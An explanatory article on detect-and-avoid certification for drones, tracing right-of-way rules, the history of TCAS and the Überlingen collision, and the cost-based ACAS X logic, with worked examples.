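# Detect and avoid certification for drones as a case study in specifying autonomous behavior

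## The duty to avoid other aircraft and the terms used to describe it

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the function by which an uncrewed aircraft finds other aircraft, judges the danger they pose and manoeuvres away from them. It replaces the eyes and judgement of a pilot on board. A drone needs it most when flying beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) of its operator, who then cannot watch the sky around it. Pilots have had a duty to avoid each other since the first years of flight, and have used their judgement to fulfil it. For drones, regulators and engineers have had to restate that duty as distances, times, algorithms and pass marks in simulation, drawing on decades of work on collision avoidance equipment for airliners. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) recommend that work as a case study for other automated systems that make high-stakes decisions.

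Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 300 feet over farmland, several miles from its operator, while a crop duster that doesn't broadcast its position sprays a nearby field. Both flights can be lawful. Under § 137.49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a pilot spraying crops away from congested areas may fly below 500 feet, including during the turns between passes. The pilot may also not be required to carry ADS-B Out, the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position to any receiver in range. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires it only in certain airspace, such as the area within 30 nautical miles of certain airports, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists crop dusters among the aircraft that can stay outside that airspace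 altogether.

The eCFR's *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* requires a small drone to yield to every other aircraft and prohibits it from passing over, under or ahead of one "unless well clear". To fly the drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), its operator also needs a waiver or exemption and must explain to the FAA how the drone will detect traffic. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025, and GAO found that most were for drones using ADS-B In, a receiver for position broadcasts. That receiver would not detect this crop duster, so the drone needs a camera, microphones or a radar on the ground. Cameras do not reliably distinguish aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and road noise, and a ground radar covers only one area.

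The crop duster's pilot has the right of way but must still look out for other aircraft. A small drone is hard to see, and cockpit electronics are unlikely to help because US rules generally bar small drones from using ADS-B Out, to avoid saturating the frequency. Drones do broadcast a short-range identification signal called Remote ID, but FAA officials told GAO that it was never meant to let pilots detect them. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, a rule proposed in August 2025, would give a drone that broadcasts its position right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December.

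### A duty without a number

Under the eCFR's *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules*, everyone operating an aircraft must keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" whenever weather permits, whether flying under instrument or visual flight rules. When two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has the right of way. Pilots meeting head-on both turn right, and a pilot overtaking another passes on the right. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear".

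The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, uses similar wording in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, published as *Rules of the Air* (2024). The annex adds that a pilot passing another aircraft must allow for wake turbulence, and that the aircraft with the right of way must hold its heading and speed. The US section does not require that aircraft to hold course, so a drone's designer cannot assume from it that the crop duster will fly straight on.

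Annex 2 gives no figure for "well clear" and does not include the term in its chapter of definitions, though it does give figures for other rules. An overtaking aircraft is one that approaches another from behind at less than 70 degrees to the other's centreline, and aircraft in a formation must stay within 1 kilometre of the leader horizontally and 30 metres vertically. Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, calls ICAO's use of "well clear" purely qualitative.

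To apply the rule, a drone's software needs a test that takes estimates of position and velocity and returns yes or no. The test could measure distance or the time left before the aircraft meet. A gap of 1,000 feet may be ample behind a departing glider but far too small in front of a jet. Pilots judge such cases by eye, and two good pilots may judge them differently. An investigator can assess a pilot's choice afterwards, but a programmer has to specify the answer in advance for every encounter geometry.

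Other parts of the duty are also open-ended. Under ICAO's rules, a pilot may depart from the rules of the air when safety makes it "absolutely necessary", and always keeps the responsibility to take whatever action "will best avert collision". A pilot can use judgment here, but in software this amounts to an exception with no stated trigger. ICAO's definition of detect and avoid replaces the pilot's eyes with the capability to "see, sense or detect" traffic, which helps with detection but leaves "the appropriate action" undefined. Standards committees began to publish numerical boundaries for well clear only in the 2010s, initially for large drones.

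### Three layers of protection

Staying well clear is one part of what ICAO calls "conflict management". The operational concept that ICAO presented to an air navigation conference in 2003 defines this as limiting the risk of collision to an acceptable level, and divides it into three layers.

*Strategic conflict management* covers planning and airspace design, mostly before take-off. Katz and colleagues give the example of assigning eastbound aircraft to odd altitudes and westbound aircraft to even ones. The delivery company might route its drones around the farm's fields on spraying days.

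*Separation provision* means keeping aircraft in flight at least a set minimum distance apart. Controllers do much of this, but where no controller is separating the traffic, pilots do it themselves by watching for other aircraft and remaining well clear of them. ICAO says everyone must know beforehand who the "separator" is, the agent responsible for keeping an aircraft away from a given hazard. No controller is involved in the case of the drone and the crop duster, so the two operators are the separators.

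*Collision avoidance* comes into play when separation has failed. It is a last-resort manoeuvre, usually within the final minute before an impending collision.

ICAO's secretariat distinguished collision avoidance from separation in *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003). According to the paper, planners may not count collision avoidance equipment when they calculate whether a separation method is safe enough. The secretariat rejected the argument, current at the time, that the equipment could pay for itself by letting aircraft fly closer together. Collision avoidance must also not depend on the components that provide separation, because it exists for when those components fail. The two still have to be compatible, so correctly separated aircraft should not set off collision avoidance manoeuvres.

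This principle is hard to follow on small drones, because a DAA system often handles both remaining well clear and collision avoidance, and the drone has little room for duplicate sensors. If one camera serves both functions and misses the crop duster, both fail.

*The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA study by Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025), places current drone technology within ICAO's scheme. Uncrewed aircraft traffic management (UTM), in which operators share flight plans through service providers, belongs mainly to strategic conflict management. DAA covers close-range separation and collision avoidance. The study describes a gap between the two, where automation would separate aircraft earlier than DAA does and with knowledge of each other's intentions. It also notes that US regulations offered no basis for authorising operators to use automation as their means of separation.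 The drone waivers are exceptions, which the FAA grants one application at a time.

### The vocabulary of an encounter

Engineers call the aircraft that carries the avoidance system the *ownship* and the aircraft it must avoid the *intruder*. Over the farm, the drone is the ownship and the crop duster is the intruder, regardless of which has the right of way.

The *closest point of approach* is the moment at which the distance between the two is smallest. Say the drone hovers at 300 feet to make its delivery. The crop duster is flying level at 250 feet, at 200 feet per second (about 120 knots), along a line that will pass 300 feet to one side of the drone, and it still has 6,000 feet to go before it draws level. If nothing changes, the closest point of approach is 30 seconds away, at a horizontal distance of 300 feet. In general, with **r** for the intruder's horizontal position relative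 to the ownship and **v** for its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is

t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the miss distance is the length of **r** + **v**t. The calculation assumes that both aircraft keep their present velocity. A crop duster about to turn for its next pass will not.

A *cooperative* aircraft transmits signals that others can use to locate it, through either a transponder (a radio that replies to interrogation signals) or automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B). A *non-cooperative* aircraft transmits no such signals, so others can find it only with sensors such as radar, cameras or microphones. An aircraft can be non-cooperative without its pilot intending to hide it; gliders and balloons, for example, often have no electrical system to run a transmitter.

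A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are both within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically. The drone and the crop duster, 300 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, would have an NMAC without touching. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers count NMACs instead of collisions so that a simulation can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. They say fewer than one in ten NMACs would be a collision. The dimensions suit crewed aircraft, and some researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. If the drone climbed 60 feet, the vertical gap would grow to 110 feet and it would avoid the NMAC, but the law does not specify whether it would then be well clear.

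The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system in use, divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. If 10 encounters in every 1,000 end in an NMAC without the system and 2 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio above 1 means that the system makes an NMAC more likely. Engineers usually estimate both probabilities by simulation. The ratio does not distinguish between NMACs that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused.

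### Who makes the rules and who writes the standards

ICAO adopts international standards, which its member states agree to follow. A state that cannot comply must notify ICAO of the difference. National and regional authorities set the rules that bind operators and manufacturers. In the United States, these rules come from the FAA. In the European Union, they come from the European Commission and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

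Most of the engineering detail comes from standards bodies. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe run committees in which regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, system designers, and pilots' and controllers' unions work towards consensus. ASTM International, which covers a much wider range of subjects, has written a DAA standard for drones at low altitude. Compliance with these documents is voluntary in principle, though Riedel notes that it greatly helps a manufacturer seeking certification. Standards for airliner collision avoidance equipment are tied more closely to regulation. According to Katz and colleagues, the FAA issues a Technical Standard Order that adopts the committee's document with some additions and deletions, EASA issues a European counterpart, and manufacturers build to those orders. Installing the unit on a particular type of aircraft requires a further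 approval.

The documents themselves run to as many as 2,000 pages and differ in how close they come to the hardware:

| Document | Content | What it might contain for the drone over the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Operational services and environment definition (OSED) | The system in its setting, mostly in words | Low flight among aircraft that may not broadcast |
| Minimum aviation system performance standard (MASPS) | Requirements on the whole system, shared out among its parts, with no choice of technology | How reliably the system must detect such aircraft in time to stay well clear |
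| Minimum operational performance standards (MOPS) | Requirements on specific equipment, down to pulse lengths and tolerances | The range at which a given radar must pick up a small aeroplane |

DAA standards have been developed out of order, rather than each document following from the one above it. RTCA published MOPS for several components without a MASPS above them, while EUROCAE published a MASPS and was still drafting the matching MOPS when Riedel surveyed the field in April 2025. No DAA system then had a complete set of standards. A missing system-level standard matters because components can each pass their own tests when no one has specified what they must achieve together.

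### Specification, design and evidence

A *specification* states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for a test or a proof to show whether it complies. A *design* is one attempt to meet the specification, made up of sensors, a method of choosing manoeuvres, and code. *Evidence* is whatever shows that the design meets the specification, such as simulations, flight tests or mathematical proofs.

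The farm encounter shows why it is useful to distinguish the specification, the design and the evidence. A specification might require a risk ratio of 0.2 or less against aircraft that broadcast their position. The design is an ADS-B receiver with a rule for climbing out of the way, and the evidence is a million simulated encounters in which it achieves 0.15. The drone meets the specification but may still hit the crop duster, because the specification left out aircraft that broadcast nothing. Now suppose the specification covers all aircraft, but the engineers simulated only the ones that broadcast. The same design still can't detect the others, and the simulations don't reveal the problem. If the engineers had simulated the others as well, they would have seen the failures, and the remedy would have been a better sensor.

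Some aviation documents with "performance standards" in their titles also contain designs. The MOPS for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry today, include the avoidance logic as pseudocode, and those for its successor, ACAS X, include it as working code in the Julia programming language. A manufacturer complies with that part of the standard by reproducing the published logic faithfully, but compliance is not evidence that the logic prevents collisions. That evidence has to exist before the standard is published. According to Katz and colleagues, the design team presents its safety and alerting results to the committee as the work proceeds, and others in the field often evaluate the system independently. Among the DAA standards that Riedel reviewed, only the ACAS X family supplies algorithms in this way. The others set requirements and leave the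 choice of algorithm to the manufacturer, who then has to produce evidence for it.

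## 1956 to 2002: collision avoidance as written rules

Three collisions over the United States led to TCAS. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Riedel credits that accident with the founding of the FAA. It also prompted airlines and authorities to look for a device that would act when controllers failed to keep aircraft apart. An FAA booklet on TCAS II, the version that airliners carry, describes the early attempts. Engineers first tried passive systems that needed nothing from the other aircraft, but these proved impractical because two aircraft avoiding each other must choose compatible manoeuvres, which requires a reliable radio link. Later designs worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would give too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports. The designs also protected an aircraft only against others with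 the same equipment.

In the 1970s the FAA began basing its collision avoidance work on the transponders that most aircraft already carried for air traffic control. It increased its effort after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, and named the system TCAS in 1981. After another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS. Airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it in US airspace by the end of 1993, and ICAO required it on large aircraft worldwide in 2003.

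### From range to advisory

TCAS interrogates nearby transponders once a second, and most reply with their altitude. It calculates the slant range, the straight-line distance to the other aircraft, from the time the reply takes. Its directional antenna measures bearing too coarsely to show whether a left or right turn would help, so TCAS advises only vertical manoeuvres. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

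In the years before satellite navigation, these measurements could not supply the intruder's full velocity, so TCAS could not predict by how much the two aircraft would miss. According to Riedel, the designers therefore set the miss distance to zero, treating every approaching aircraft as if it were on a collision course. The time to closest approach then needs only two quantities:

τ = range ÷ closing speed

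This time, called *tau*, is exact on a collision course and too long on any other course. For the crop duster in the previous section, which passes 300 feet to one side of the drone, tau is almost exact at 30 seconds. When the aeroplane has 300 feet left to fly before it passes the drone, tau is about 3 seconds, but the actual time is 1.5 seconds.

TCAS calculates a second tau for the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. When both taus fall below a first set of thresholds, the crew hears "traffic, traffic", a *traffic advisory* that tells them to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. Below a second set, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The FAA booklet gives these thresholds for resolution advisories:

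| Own altitude (feet) | Time threshold (seconds) | Distance threshold (nautical miles) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 15 | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 20 | 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 25 | 0.55 | 350 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 30 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 35 | 1.10 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |

Below about 1,000 feet above the ground TCAS gives no resolution advisories at all, partly because a descent there could end in the terrain.

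The distance column is needed because a time threshold alone gives too little warning when aircraft close slowly. If two jets at 30,000 feet meet head-on at 1,500 feet per second, a 35-second threshold triggers the advisory when they are 52,500 feet apart, more than eight nautical miles. If one instead drifts towards the other at 20 feet per second, the same threshold triggers it at 700 feet. If either jet then turned and raised the closing speed to 200 feet per second, only 3.5 seconds would remain. The distance threshold of 1.10 nautical miles, about 6,700 feet, triggers the advisory about five minutes earlier. A formula called modified tau combines the time and distance thresholds, and standards committees later reused it to define "well clear" for large drones. A fixed altitude threshold similarly protects aircraft that are close in height but converging slowly.

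Once an intruder counts as a threat, TCAS chooses whether its own aircraft should climb or descend. It projects a path for each option, assuming that the intruder continues in a straight line. It also assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point, unless that means crossing the intruder's altitude and the other direction gives at least the separation in the table's last column without crossing.

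TCAS then sets the strength of the advisory. It tries the possible vertical speeds in the chosen direction and selects the one that disturbs the flight least while still giving the required separation. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives the example of an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute towards an intruder below, with 400 feet of separation required. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, "climb".

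These calculations depend heavily on the assumed pilot response. In the 35 seconds available at cruising altitude, a level aircraft whose pilot responds as assumed, beginning after five seconds, gains about 710 feet, well above the 600 required. If the pilot takes ten seconds to begin, the gain is about 585 feet, short of the requirement. TCAS keeps checking after the first advisory and can strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or, under certain conditions, reverse it.

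### Leader and follower

Two equipped aircraft must not both climb. The first to declare the other a threat chooses its own direction and sends a message restricting the other to the opposite direction. The second then works out its own advisory within that restriction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. Every modern transponder has a unique 24-bit address.

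Katz and colleagues describe this as a leader-follower scheme in which the aircraft with the lower address leads. They note that a joint calculation using both aircraft's measurements could in principle find better pairs of manoeuvres, but it would need more communication and would cope badly with high uncertainty. Once both aircraft have their advisories, only the leader can start a reversal, and the follower reverses when instructed.

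### The estimated benefit

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold when one of the two aircraft carries it (a risk ratio of roughly 0.13), and about 62-fold when both do and both crews respond (roughly 0.016). These figures come from modelling and simulation because mid-air collisions are too rare to compare their rates with and without TCAS. The collision rate for jet transports fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, but radar, procedures and training also improved over that period, so the effect of TCAS cannot be isolated from the accident record.

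According to the FAA booklet, the safety studies also found that TCAS would induce some near mid-air collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without it. Regulators accepted this tradeoff. The benefit depended heavily on pilots following the advisories. In Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of European airspace, the risk ratio was 0.02 when both pilots followed them and 0.23 when one did not respond.

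### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided over the German town of Überlingen, near Lake Constance, with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots, and everyone on both aircraft died. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and both had working TCAS.

The separation layer had already failed. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes a single controller in Zurich working two stations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger on their screens could not reach him. He also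 kept having to turn to the other station to handle a delayed Airbus.

Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend. As its pilots pushed the nose down, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. "It says climb," said the Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and reported traffic to their right, though the Boeing was on their left.

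The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS's instruction to descend. They reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not hear them. TCAS strengthened its advisories on both aircraft, to "increase descent" on the Boeing and "increase climb" on the Tupolev. The Tupolev kept descending, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The two crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's operations manual called air traffic control instructions "the most important tool" and TCAS an additional instrument, according to the FAA's study of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The equipment maker's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual followed an FAA circular that clearly required crews to obey TCAS advisories. One of the assumptions the FAA lists behind the accident is that crews would not manoeuvre in the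 opposite direction to an advisory.

That assumption was in the code as well as the manuals. With half a minute left, a reversal could have saved both aircraft, because the Tupolev's crew were already descending and the Boeing's crew were obeying whatever TCAS told them. Kuchar and Drumm explain why it never came. Version 7 of the logic allowed a reversal only under four conditions:

1. The aircraft starting it had the lower address.
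2. The current advisory, if followed, would leave too little separation.
3. The reversed advisory would give enough.
4. The aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Tupolev had the lower address. To test the second condition, its TCAS projected the aircraft's path as if it were obeying "climb", and until the last few seconds that path gave adequate separation. The unit had the Tupolev's actual altitude throughout, but this calculation did not account for its descent. If the Boeing had had the lower address, the fourth condition would still have blocked a reversal, because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet vertically as they descended. Designers had added that condition to prevent reversals just as aircraft crossed in altitude.

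There had been a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two airliners' flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him and disregarded a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS instruction. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision, though the 747's last manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on board. Japanese investigators did not send ICAO their recommendations, which stressed that crews must always comply with TCAS advisories, until a few weeks after Überlingen.

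### New rules for crews and for the code

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. The FAA booklet, revised for a later version of TCAS, tells pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction and never to manoeuvre against an advisory. Controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported following it. The BFU also asked ICAO for consistent rules and training, and for a link that would show advisories to controllers.

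Better training could reduce disobedience, but measurements suggested that disobedience was common. Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre that had helped to develop TCAS, recorded pilots' responses to climb advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Kuchar and Drumm report that only 13% of responses matched those assumed in the TCAS logic. In another 63%, pilots went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of those who went the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that more than fifty times a year in Europe, one crew in an encounter flew against its advisory and TCAS did not reverse its advisories. That was enough to cause a collision about once every four years.

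Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed two changes to the reversal rules. TCAS would compare the aircraft's recent vertical motion with the advisory and, if the two did not match, project the path from the actual vertical speed. It would also drop the 100-foot condition. Together, the changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had the lower address. Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters in which one of two equipped aircraft disobeyed its advisory. Where the proposal made a difference, it increased separation in 92% of cases and prevented a near mid-air collision in 22%. In 2% it caused one that the old logic would have avoided. New reversal logic for these "vertical chases" entered the standard as Version 7.1 in June 2008, six years after the accident.

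The same assumption about timing is harder to meet when the pilot is remote. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of TCAS on Global Hawk, a large US military drone, in which collision risk rose sharply once the response delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds. With long enough delays, a collision could be more likely with TCAS than without it.

### Why the rules became hard to change

Version 7.1 also fixed a wording problem. In Version 6.04a, from 1993, the message to climbing pilots was "reduce climb". Version 7.0, approved in 1997, replaced this and similar messages with "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to slow the climb or descent, but some pilots did the reverse and flew closer to the intruder. Version 7.1 changed the message to "level off, level off". Levelling off is often a stronger manoeuvre than the encounter needs, so the change required an exception to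 the rule of choosing the weakest sufficient advisory. The reversal logic that failed at Überlingen also came from Version 7.0, which had extended reversals to encounters between two equipped aircraft.

Katz and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the logic's form, a large set of if-then rules acting on straight-line projections. Changing one rule or threshold can alter collision risk and alert rates in encounters the rule's author never considered, so even small edits need extensive analysis before approval.

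Nuisance alerts were a main reason people wanted to edit the rules. TCAS cannot detect when pilots are safely keeping apart by eye, as they often do in clear weather on approaches to parallel runways. Around Boston, Lincoln Laboratory counted 1,725 resolution advisories in some 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. This was about ten times the rate near European airports, and Kuchar and Drumm attribute the difference partly to the American use of visual separation. Nuisance alerts became more frequent as traffic grew denser. Shorter warning times would reduce them but leave pilots less time to escape a real collision. Leaving the alerts as they were risked teaching pilots to ignore advisories, and the whole estimated benefit depended on pilots following them.

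*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), a Lincoln Laboratory article, said that planned changes to airspace would require substantial modification of TCAS. By then the FAA was supporting work on ACAS X, for which designers would set penalties for collisions and alerts, and a computer would work out the advisories from them.

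## 2008 to 2018: collision avoidance computed from stated costs

The designers of ACAS X replaced the hand-written rules of TCAS with logic computed from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave in close encounters and a cost for each bad outcome. The FAA's TCAS office began funding this research in 2009. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) tried the idea on a simplified problem, with no uncertainty about where the two aircraft were and no way to change an advisory after issuing it. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) lifted these restrictions. It argued that engineers can state goals and model aircraft behavior more easily than they can write robust rules, and that computers are better than people at handling the many unlikely ways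 an encounter can unfold.

### The encounter as a decision problem

ACAS X treats an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment
- a set of actions, here the possible advisories and "no advisory"
- a transition model T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ one second later
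- a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For vertical advisories, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Values in the 2011 table |
|---|---|---|
| h | Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 |
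| ḣ₀ | Ownship's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 |
| ḣ₁ | Intruder's vertical speed | The same |
| τ | Time until the aircraft meet horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, every second |
| s_RA | Advisory in force and time left before the pilot responds | 23 possibilities |

Multiplying the number of values gives about 8.7 million states.

In the simplest transition model, the pilot begins to follow a first advisory after exactly five seconds, as TCAS assumes. At other times both aircraft accelerate up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. Later versions replaced the fixed delay with a range of delays, each with its own probability, so that the computation accounted for pilots who respond slowly.

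The 2011 version assigned a cost of 1 to an NMAC and 0.01 to a first alert. Reversing an advisory added 0.01, and strengthening one added 0.009. Each second without an advisory earned a reward of 0.0001, which encouraged the system to stop alerting once the danger had passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos said they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily". With these values, an alert is justified, other things being equal, only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

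The vertical state includes no horizontal positions, because every added variable multiplies the size of the table. Vertical advisories hardly affect horizontal motion, so the designers calculated horizontal motion separately. A second table gives the probability of each value of τ for a given horizontal geometry, and the system uses those probabilities to weight the costs in the first table. Some drones climb too slowly to rely on vertical escape, so the versions for them, such as ACAS Xu, also have a horizontal logic. According to Katz and colleagues, the state for ACAS Xu's horizontal logic consists of range, bearing, relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

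### Working backwards from the collision

The best advisory now depends on what the system will do in later seconds. *Dynamic programming* deals with this by starting at the end, when the outcome is known, and working backwards one second at a time:

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · min_a′ J_(k−1)(s′, a′)

Here J_k(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k steps to go, then taking the best action at every later step. The sum is over all possible next states.

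In an example small enough to work by hand, relative altitude changes in whole steps. At each time step, it stays the same with probability 1/2, rises one step with probability 1/4, or falls one step with probability 1/4. A climb advisory adds one step to this random change, and a descend advisory subtracts one. A relative altitude of zero at time zero is a collision and costs 100, and each time step with an advisory costs 1.

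The calculation begins one step before time zero:

- At altitude 0, waiting leaves a 1/2 chance of collision and costs 50. Climbing costs 1 + ¼ × 100 = 26, so the best available cost is 26.
- At altitude 1, waiting costs ¼ × 100 = 25. Climbing costs 1 and removes the risk, so the best cost is 1. At altitude −1, descending does the same.
- At altitude 2 or −2, chance cannot bring the aircraft to zero in one step, so waiting costs 0.

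Two steps before time zero, at altitude 0, these results give:

- wait: ½ × 26 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 13.5
- climb: 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 26 = 8

The system should climb. (Descending also costs 8, so a real system needs a rule for breaking ties.)

Now let an advisory cost 10. One step before time zero, the best costs become 35 at altitude 0, 10 at altitudes 1 and −1, and 0 at altitudes 2 and −2. Two steps before, at altitude 0:

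- wait: ½ × 35 + ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 10 = 22.5
- climb: 10 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 35 = 23.75

The system should now wait. The switch comes when an advisory costs about 8.3.

From this starting point, the probability of collision without any system is 37.5%. The policy computed with an advisory cost of 1 reduces it to 6.25% and gives the pilot 1.75 advisories on average. The policy computed with a cost of 10 reduces it only to 12.5%, with one advisory on average. The risk ratios are about 0.17 and 0.33.

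Both calculations used the same aircraft, probabilities and algorithm, and each resulting policy is optimal for its own costs. A requirement to "prevent collisions without unnecessary alerts" would allow either policy. To specify which one is required, someone has to set the cost of an advisory relative to the cost of a collision, so the cost weights are part of the specification.

### What the full table does

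The calculation for the 8.7 million states took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table. In flight, the system looks up the current state once a second and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated head-on encounter, the expected costs were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised a descent, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically.

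The engineers could not review a table of millions of numbers like a list of rules, so they plotted the best action for slices of it. Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, the optimised logic, unlike TCAS, often waits to alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

The plots also showed how mistakes in the model affected the system's behaviour. The early logic never gave a first alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because its model pilot always took exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert that late carried a cost and could do no good. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, and once the model allowed for this, the system gave first alerts in those last seconds too. An early version also gave 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways.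 *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* attributes this to the model, which did not include such approaches. ACAS Xo, a companion to the airliner version ACAS Xa, addressed the problem with a separate table for the aircraft on the neighbouring approach.

In a million simulated head-on encounters, the 2011 logic had 3 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and TCAS had 169, and the 2011 logic alerted about 31% less often. The comparison favoured the 2011 logic because the encounters came from the same model used to optimise it. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore also tested it on an encounter model fitted to nine months of radar recordings. Its probability of an NMAC was about 0.0009, compared with 0.011 for TCAS, at almost the same alert rate.

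A more cautious variant assumed, at every step, the worst of three models of how erratically aircraft fly. With an alert cost of 0.01, it had an NMAC probability of 0.0003 and alerted in 96% of encounters. Raising the cost to 0.1 cut alerts to 83% of encounters but increased the NMAC probability to 0.0029. Both settings were safer than TCAS in this test, so comparing them with TCAS was not enough to choose between them.

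### Choosing when the position is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the system knows the state exactly. In practice, transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and bearing measurements are poor. TCAS works from a single best estimate. ACAS X keeps a *belief*, a set of possible states with a probability b(s) for each, and chooses the action that minimises

Σ_s b(s) · J(s, a)

This method is called QMDP. It averages the costs in the table over the states the aircraft might be in.

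The small example shows the effect. With an advisory cost of 1 and two steps to go, suppose the system thinks it is one step below the intruder with probability 55% and one step above with probability 45%. The table gives these costs:

| | One step below (55%) | One step above (45%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 1.25 | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| Wait | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Climb | 14.5 | 1.25 | 8.5 |

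A system that acted on the likelier position would descend, with a 45% chance of manoeuvring towards the intruder. QMDP waits.

QMDP accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that the state will be known exactly at the next step. The cost of 7 for waiting is therefore too low if the next measurement is as poor as this one. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that QMDP works well on many problems but tends to fail where some actions would reduce the uncertainty, because it does not count that benefit.

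### Costs added in flight

A descend advisory is dangerous near the ground, but adding height above ground to the state would multiply the table's size again. ACAS X handles cases like this with *online costs*, which it adds to the values from the table before choosing an advisory. A large online cost on descending at low altitude rules out that advisory without changing the table. Other online costs reflect what a particular type of aircraft can do.

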